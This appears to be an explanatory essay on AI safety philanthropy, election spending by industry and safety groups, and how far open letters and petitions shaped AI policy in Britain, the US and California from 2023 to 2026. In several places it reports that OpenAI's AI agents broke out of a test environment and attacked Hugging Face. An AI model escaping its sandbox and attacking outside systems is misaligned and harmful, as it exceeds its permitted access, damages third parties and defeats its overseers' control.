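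Nobody publishes complete figures for AI safety spending over time. The longest comparable figures come from two philanthropic funders. One is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical safety research, security and building up the field. The other is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, mostly to reduce extinction risk from AI.

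| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not given | $33 million | ChatGPT spreads, Hinton leaves Google |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | Hinton wins a Nobel Prize |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | $64 million | AI agents break into Hugging Face |

For earlier years there is only a rough total. According to an outside analysis repeated by Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, or 12 percent of its giving. This total can't be combined with the table, because together they would imply that half the money was spent in 2024 alone, and the analysis probably used a narrower definition of AI safety.

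Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers more of the field. Its figures for 13 funders add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Both totals are approximate and count some money twice, when one funder gives through another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, is higher because it includes a second fund that also covers other catastrophes.

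Commitments also differ from spending, because large grants can last for years. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its large grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

AI has evidently become a respectable subject for traditional foundations, but they have mostly funded work on problems other than extinction. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, Mellon and Packard, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, jobs, education, culture and security. The MacArthur Foundation, which had left nuclear security less than two years earlier, leads the coalition with the Omidyar Network. Little of this money seems intended for extinction risk, so adding it to the figures above would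 be misleading. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, worth $450,000 in total, for meetings of leading scientists on AI risk.

Britain's spending has been the most visible of any government's. It announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a week before Hinton's departure became public. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which has had a budget of about £66 million a year. The United States gave its own institute up to $10 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says government institutes have had trouble keeping staff (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

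The largest gap concerns companies, which employ many of the field's researchers but don't publish what they spend on safety. That spending would also be hard to define, since training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product. Companies' support for outsiders is easier to see. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts a joint fund from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists at just over $10 million since 2023, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

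### Endorsements, ChatGPT or a few fortunes?

SFF's figures are a useful test because for years they reflected the decisions of one donor, Tallinn. His giving stayed between $33 million and $41 million while ChatGPT spread and Hinton won his Nobel Prize. The jump to $64 million in 2026 came from a second donor, Moskovitz, who provided $29 million of the main round. Tallinn gave $34 million, about as much as before. He had been convinced of the risk for more than a decade, so he had little to learn from any endorsement.

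Coefficient Giving attributes its own increase to rapid progress in AI, the success of AI programmers, the revenue of AI companies and its staff's experience of using the systems. Founders Pledge, a smaller funder, gives a similar reason in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, citing a model that could break into computer networks by itself. Neither mentions a famous supporter. These explanations may be incomplete, because grantmakers prefer to credit evidence rather than respected people, although Karnofsky had admitted to caring about experts' reactions.

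The timing also suggests that funding grew because of advances in the technology, not ChatGPT's fame alone. Open Philanthropy chose AI risk as a cause long before ChatGPT's release, and its largest funding increases came two to four years after it, as AI systems became able to do much longer tasks. ChatGPT's clearest effect was on governments. Britain's taskforce followed within five months, although campaigners were also issuing warnings that spring. The early response in philanthropy is hard to measure because FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released.

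Some of the growth simply reflects richer donors. Moskovitz's fortune comes largely from shares in Facebook's parent company, whose price rose from about $90 in November 2022 to over $700 in mid-2025. Coefficient Giving gave roughly $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and expects to give $2 billion in 2026. Subtracting AI safety leaves about $650 million and $1 billion for everything else, an increase of 54 percent. If AI safety had grown at the same rate, it would have received

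$351 million × 1.54 ≈ $540 million

in 2026 instead of $1 billion. On these rounded figures, wealth and general expansion explain a little under a third of the increase, and a decision to favour AI explains the rest.

Coefficient Giving is also expanding to prepare for a wave of new donors. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, and Smith cites an estimate that this will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The money to reduce AI risk would then come from the same boom that creates the risk. The cause's standing may matter most with these new donors, because employees who suddenly become rich can choose among many causes. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. Asking donors like him when and why they first took the subject seriously would be a better test of whether funding followed standing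 than comparing annual totals.

Not every safety funder benefited. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave mostly small grants to individuals, paid out $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in 2026. Its managers blamed friction within their institution, which was unrelated to AI safety's standing.

### Money on the other side

As concern about AI reached legislators, the industry began paying to elect legislators sympathetic to it. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light national regulation, started in August 2025. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reported pledges of $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and $50 million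 from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman withdrew half of his pledge after OpenAI's employees objected.

A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that half of the $80 million raised by the network's main organisation had come from Anthropic. An AI company was the largest known donor to the safety side, so this wasn't a contest between industry and its critics.

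| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the groups' own or press totals | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two races were still undecided. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports lower spending, based on official filings up to 20 October, of about $34 million by the industry network and $39 million by groups favouring safeguards. Spending in the last two weeks and on other kinds of advertising may explain the difference.

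The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary, 39 percent to 35. Three years after FTX failed, his opponents ran an advertisement claiming that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried backed him. Popular Information calls this inaccurate, reporting that Bores had received money from people associated with effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had also supported.

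The industry network's spending didn't reliably win agreement either. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. The political spending is also small compared with the $1.85 billion that Manifund's list implies for safety philanthropy in 2026. But American charities can't spend money to elect candidates, and a few million dollars in a primary may influence legislators more than a much larger research grant.

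### Did a few donors buy the cause its prominence?

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Some facts support him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this supplied staff to AI companies, think tanks and government. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2016 that effective altruists were largely responsible for the attention the issue had received. Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of the field's philanthropic money in 2025, according to Manifund's figures.

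The evidence that AI safety donors bought public opinion is poor. Most of their money went to research and to persuading specialists, and Americans still worry less about AI causing extinction than about its effects on jobs and children. Hinton gave up a job at Google to issue his warnings, and he had become famous without help from safety donors. The money probably helped experts who were already worried find colleagues, salaries and an audience.

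Berger's defence is that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong moral argument but lack a majority of voters or paying customers. Smith notes that Redwood was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Berger says this kind of organisation clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropic money. That is a good reason to fund such work, but it doesn't address how much influence one funder has over a field. SFF's organisers, for instance, say they don't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, which means a few people are deciding which kinds of warning get funded.

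Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complains that money going to opposing camps has polarised the subject and drawn attention away from civil rights. Critics also suspect that Moskovitz and Tallinn want rules that would favour Anthropic, because both were early investors in it. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest. In contrast to Sacks's charge, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

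## Have open letters and famous signatories changed AI policy?

An open letter costs almost nothing compared with an election campaign, and people worried about AI have published a series of them since 2023. The signers include many of the best-known AI scientists, a British duke and Donald Trump's former chief strategist. A letter probably changed policy if officials cited it soon after it was published and then did something it asked for that they had not already planned. Few of these letters meet that standard, partly because several asked for very little.

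| Date | Letter | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training the most powerful AI for six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, heads of three leading AI companies |
| June 2024 | A Right to Warn | Protect company staff who report dangers | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
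| September 2024 | Hollywood letter | Sign California's bill SB 1047 | J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Agree on international limits by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Hinton |
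| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Adopt 33 principles | Bengio, Bannon, Susan Rice |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Develop the means to slow AI if necessary | More than 1,200 staff of AI companies |

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The pause would not have covered other AI research or systems already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree.

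No major company paused. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* notes that Musk, the most famous signer, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop.

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and lists later events such as hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. ChatGPT is a more obvious cause of most of these. Work on the European law also began well before the letter. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and in December 2022 national governments agreed on a version that already covered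 general-purpose AI.

A reply published in April 2023 by a dozen members of the European Parliament is easier to trace to the letter. The group included Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to lead work on the law. They found parts of the letter alarmist but accepted its main message, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to hold a world summit on AI. Britain held one that November.

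### Britain's change of mind

The British government wrote its AI policy paper before the pause letter came out, so the paper shows what ministers thought beforehand. It treated existential risk as serious but improbable and covered it in only a few words.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Pause letter |
| 29 March | British policy paper |
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million AI taskforce |
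| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Statement on AI Risk |
| 7 June | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park |

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". Eight days later he announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety.

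The statement can't have started the change in British policy, though. Sunak had already raised AI with other leaders at a summit in Japan, met the three chief executives, and issued a joint statement with them that mentioned existential threats.

A popular account of that meeting also conflicts with its recorded date. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting to 24 May, six days before the declaration came out. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that, on the day of the declaration's release, Sunak told broadcasters he had met the executives the previous week. He may have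 heard about the declaration while the center was still collecting signatures, or *TIME*'s sources may have confused two events.

The pause letter more plausibly influenced Sunak. Tudorache said Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after it, and that until then everyone in British politics had been "asleep at the wheel" (ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023)). But Tudorache was outside the British government, and other events that spring could also explain the change. Hinton left Google, and the investor Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak later put in charge of the taskforce, wrote a widely read article about the race to build "God-like AI". Researchers on existential risk also had private access to Downing Street, where one think tank presented a paper on licensing the most powerful models.

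Officials mostly gave other reasons. When a parliamentary committee asked Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit, what "safety" meant there, he talked about soaring investment and the unpredictable abilities of the models due in 2024 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The foreword to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment". Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of other international groups, according to ITPro Today. Sunak also had political reasons to want a summit, since he was unpopular at home and Britain was looking for a role after leaving the European Union.

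The extinction statement made it easier for a politician to defend a policy he already favoured. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered in October, Sunak (2023) quoted it in full and argued that leaders had to act when the technology's own developers were warning them. Henry Kissinger and three other former officials gave Barack Obama similar political cover on nuclear disarmament. The Center for AI Safety had wanted the statement to have this effect. It said people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it hoped to show them how many experts agreed. Hogarth had already cited the statement in June, when he appealed to specialists to join the taskforce.

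Neither letter had called for a testing institute, and Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The statement contained no specific request, so almost any AI safety policy could count as a success for it.

### What lasted after Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration on the risks of AI. They also agreed to commission a scientific report, and Bengio, who had signed both letters, became its chair. Several AI companies promised to let governments test new models before release.

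By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. TIME also reports that the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but dropped the request when companies refused. The institute often kept its results secret and had not shown that its tests made any system safer.

International interest in safety faded sooner. The hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" there. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. But the institute survived a change of government, and its director is now Henry de Zoete, who led the work to set it up when he was Sunak's adviser (UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*). It has outlasted the attention that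 helped to create it, as Downs observed of organisations created during earlier alarms.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also cited the extinction statement in her annual speech in September 2023, and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change (ANSA, 2023). The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but by then the UN's own advisers had recommended one too, so the statement was at most an early influence.

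### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to give the government their safety test results. He had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) reported that the film helped inspire the order.

Bruce Reed, the White House aide who watched the film with Biden, made the weaker claim that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, describe months of preparation in which the Cabinet and Biden's science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden held one of his meetings with outside experts in San Francisco in June. The film opened in July, the same month the White House announced that it was drafting an order.

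Other things Biden saw and heard can explain more of the order's text than the film can. Aides showed him fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he heard how software could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. According to Boak and O'Brien, such fakes led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. Labour and civil rights groups had also pressed for protection against present harms, which feature heavily in the order. The film may have made Biden keener to sign, but no provision clearly came from it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

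### The Hollywood letter and California's laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had until the end of September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the state legislature had passed by about three to one. Hinton and Bengio had already endorsed the bill, as had more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors and musicians asked Newsom to sign it.

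Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for something risky, and so could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. Newsom had said a week before the Hollywood letter that it might have a "chilling effect" on the industry, so he was probably already leaning toward a veto.

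That same day, 17 September, he had gone to the actors' union headquarters to sign two laws against using AI to copy performers without permission. Actors had expertise and an organised membership when they asked for protection in their own trade, but on catastrophic risk they could add only their fame to the scientists' case.

A year after the veto, to the day, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener.

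| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Main penalty | State could sue over a catastrophe | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
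| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The weaker bill succeeded without a comparable celebrity campaign, so Hollywood's support can't explain the different result. Wiener had removed much of what the industry disliked, and Anthropic endorsed the new version. Newsom also had a report from experts he appointed after the veto, which recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The campaign for SB 1047 may still have mattered, because without it Newsom might not have commissioned that report.

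The signers of A Right to Warn got part of what they wanted from California's SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But SB 1047, an earlier bill, already had such a provision when they published their letter, so they may only have helped keep it in SB 53. A New York law similar to SB 53 takes effect in January 2027.

### From Prince Harry to Steve Bannon

The organisers of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence tried to win over politicians with the variety of its signers. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The organisers included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to appeal to Trump's supporters. The 30-word text calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

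More than 50,000 people signed the superintelligence statement within about a week, according to the Center for AI Safety. Its newsletter also reports an objection from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, that the statement did not explain how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a show of agreement can motivate people to work out the details. Both points are reasonable, but Ball's matters more for legislation, because a bill would have to define superintelligence and specify who judges whether scientists agree.

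In the news report Castanet carried, Tegmark said it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. He wanted to lower the prestige of what AI companies were doing, whereas most campaigners try to raise the prestige of their own cause. Campaigners against landmines and nuclear weapons have also relied on stigma. Stigma works slowly, and a company with investors to satisfy may not care much about a famous signatory's disapproval.

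A coalition of left and right helped to defeat a ban on state AI regulation before the superintelligence statement existed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from Trump's tax and spending bill. Bannon, Republican governors and child safety groups had all campaigned against the ban, and they had a specific clause to defeat and a date for the vote. Supporters of the ban tried and failed to attach a new version to a defence bill that autumn. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The statement may have helped to hold the coalition together, but nobody seems to have traced a vote or a bill to it.

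The Global Call for AI Red Lines was refused more quickly. Its signers released it in September 2025 as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 individual signers and 313 organisations. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and adds 32 other principles, on subjects as varied as monopolies and chatbots that foster addiction. These range from proposals specific enough to put directly into a bill, such as criminal penalties for executives whose products cause a catastrophe, to aims too broad for that, such as protecting "the foundational relationships that give life meaning".

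The longer list gave more groups a reason to join but made it less clear what a legislator should do first. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and added its own demands on collective bargaining and copyright. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, although he runs Microsoft's AI division and announced a superintelligence team there in November 2025. He says he wants AI that stays under human control, so he may see no contradiction, but his signature shows how little the declaration requires anyone to change.

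### Pope Leo's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical in May 2026. A year earlier, he had said that he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers during the industrial revolution. He said AI now raised similar questions about dignity and labour.

*Rerum Novarum* influenced Catholic unions and political parties for decades, so a few months is too short to judge its successor, Leo XIV's encyclical. Encyclicals don't bind governments, and earlier papal appeals on AI had little immediate effect on them. In June 2024, Pope Francis asked the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies to ban autonomous weapons, and no ban followed. Americans' response to *Laudato si'* also split along party lines in surveys, which is another reason for caution. A legislator who cited Leo XIV's encyclical and had not previously supported regulation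 would be good evidence of influence.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The campaign closest to the people in power began inside the AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried mainly that AI systems would begin to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them.

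Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later. Some signers went further in public, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

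The petition appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anything that happened afterwards could therefore be a response to the petition, the attack or both. The order of events helps to distinguish the effects of the two.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model finds hidden security flaws | The Trump administration begins to control access to advanced models |
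| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause | No known agreement |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI pauses some of its training |
| 28 July | Pacing the Frontier | Altman tells reporters that he has discussed pacing with the White House |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | OpenAI matches one of his commitments |

The American government took its strongest action in the two months before the petition, when officials forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Nolan links these decisions to export controls and to what the models could do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman also attributed OpenAI's pause to the attack, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

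The demand for a slowdown predated the attack, however. Anthropic had written in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and the petition used almost the same words. The attack probably made employees more willing to sign and officials more willing to listen. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so parts of it may repeat what company leaders had already told the government in private.

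Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the petition. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally, and he committed Anthropic to the first of these. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This is one of the clearest cases of a public statement leading to a commitment, because Altman was replying directly to Amodei. But the commitments bound only the companies that volunteered, and they covered outside evaluation, not the pace of progress.

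### What Washington agreed to

Trump refused to slow AI down. Within days of Amodei's essay, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Axios reported in September 2026. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

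He nevertheless agreed to two measures that partly match what the companies had asked for. On 25 September, after he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The petition called for an international effort, but a channel for incidents looks more like a response to the Hugging Face attack. The two governments were also negotiating over trade and military matters, and either may have wanted an easy agreement to announce. Records of who proposed the channel, and when, would show whether the petition contributed.

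On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei had already offered evaluators similar to the outside auditors, so on this point the accord mostly extended an existing promise to more companies. It doesn't require anyone to slow down, and it includes nothing like the tools the 1,200 employees wanted.

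OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month, so at least one company had publicly asked for more than it got. Congress had not passed such rules by the November midterm elections, and the members elected then do not take their seats until January 2027.

### Are the warnings hype?

Some critics think company leaders warn about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, though a warning that is good for business can also be true. The companies do exaggerate at times. Castanet describes how mathematicians ridiculed OpenAI in 2025, after a researcher claimed ChatGPT had solved open problems when it had only found existing solutions. Tegmark replied that plenty of AI is overhyped, but that the technology had still advanced faster than most people predicted. Developments since then have strengthened his case, and Hugging Face detected the July attack itself,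 so the evidence doesn't come from OpenAI alone.

Others object that talk of extinction crowds out more useful policies. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that such talk has often drawn attention away from the harm companies already do and from enforcing existing laws. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning, Cheng (2026) wrote in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask* that the companies building AI need oversight, whatever the answer to that question is. Hoes and Gilardi found no such crowding out in their experiments with members of the public, but this may not hold for legislators, who have much less time. Britain's record in 2023 gives the critics some support, since Sunak spoke about losing control of AI while promising not to rush into regulation.

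The charge that warnings serve incumbents is harder to assess. Costly rules could keep smaller competitors out, and in 2023 some critics made this argument against proposals to license advanced models. But SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small companies could afford, and three of the largest developers opposed it. A ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies from building what several of them say is their goal. Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers before releasing the 2025 statement, but did not expect them to sign. Hinton and Bengio, who did sign, don't run companies that would gain from such a ban.

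David Sacks blames AI safety donors rather than the companies, and has accused Open Philanthropy of doing more than warn about risks (Fortune, 2025). The organisation replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the dangers. Bannon's and Beck's signatures on the 2025 statement fit that reply, since both are unlikely allies for a fund started by a Democratic donor. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the opposite complaint in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that activists who hoped to slow AI have only accelerated it. OpenAI's early history partly supports this, but it is hard to argue that SB 53 or the British institute accelerated AI.

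A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports binding rules that would burden it. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, the same month he told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, as AI Now points out, his company was lobbying against a safety provision, presumably SB 1047, which OpenAI publicly opposed at that time. Amodei also signed the statement, but his company wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Their signatures did not indicate how their companies would respond to an actual bill.
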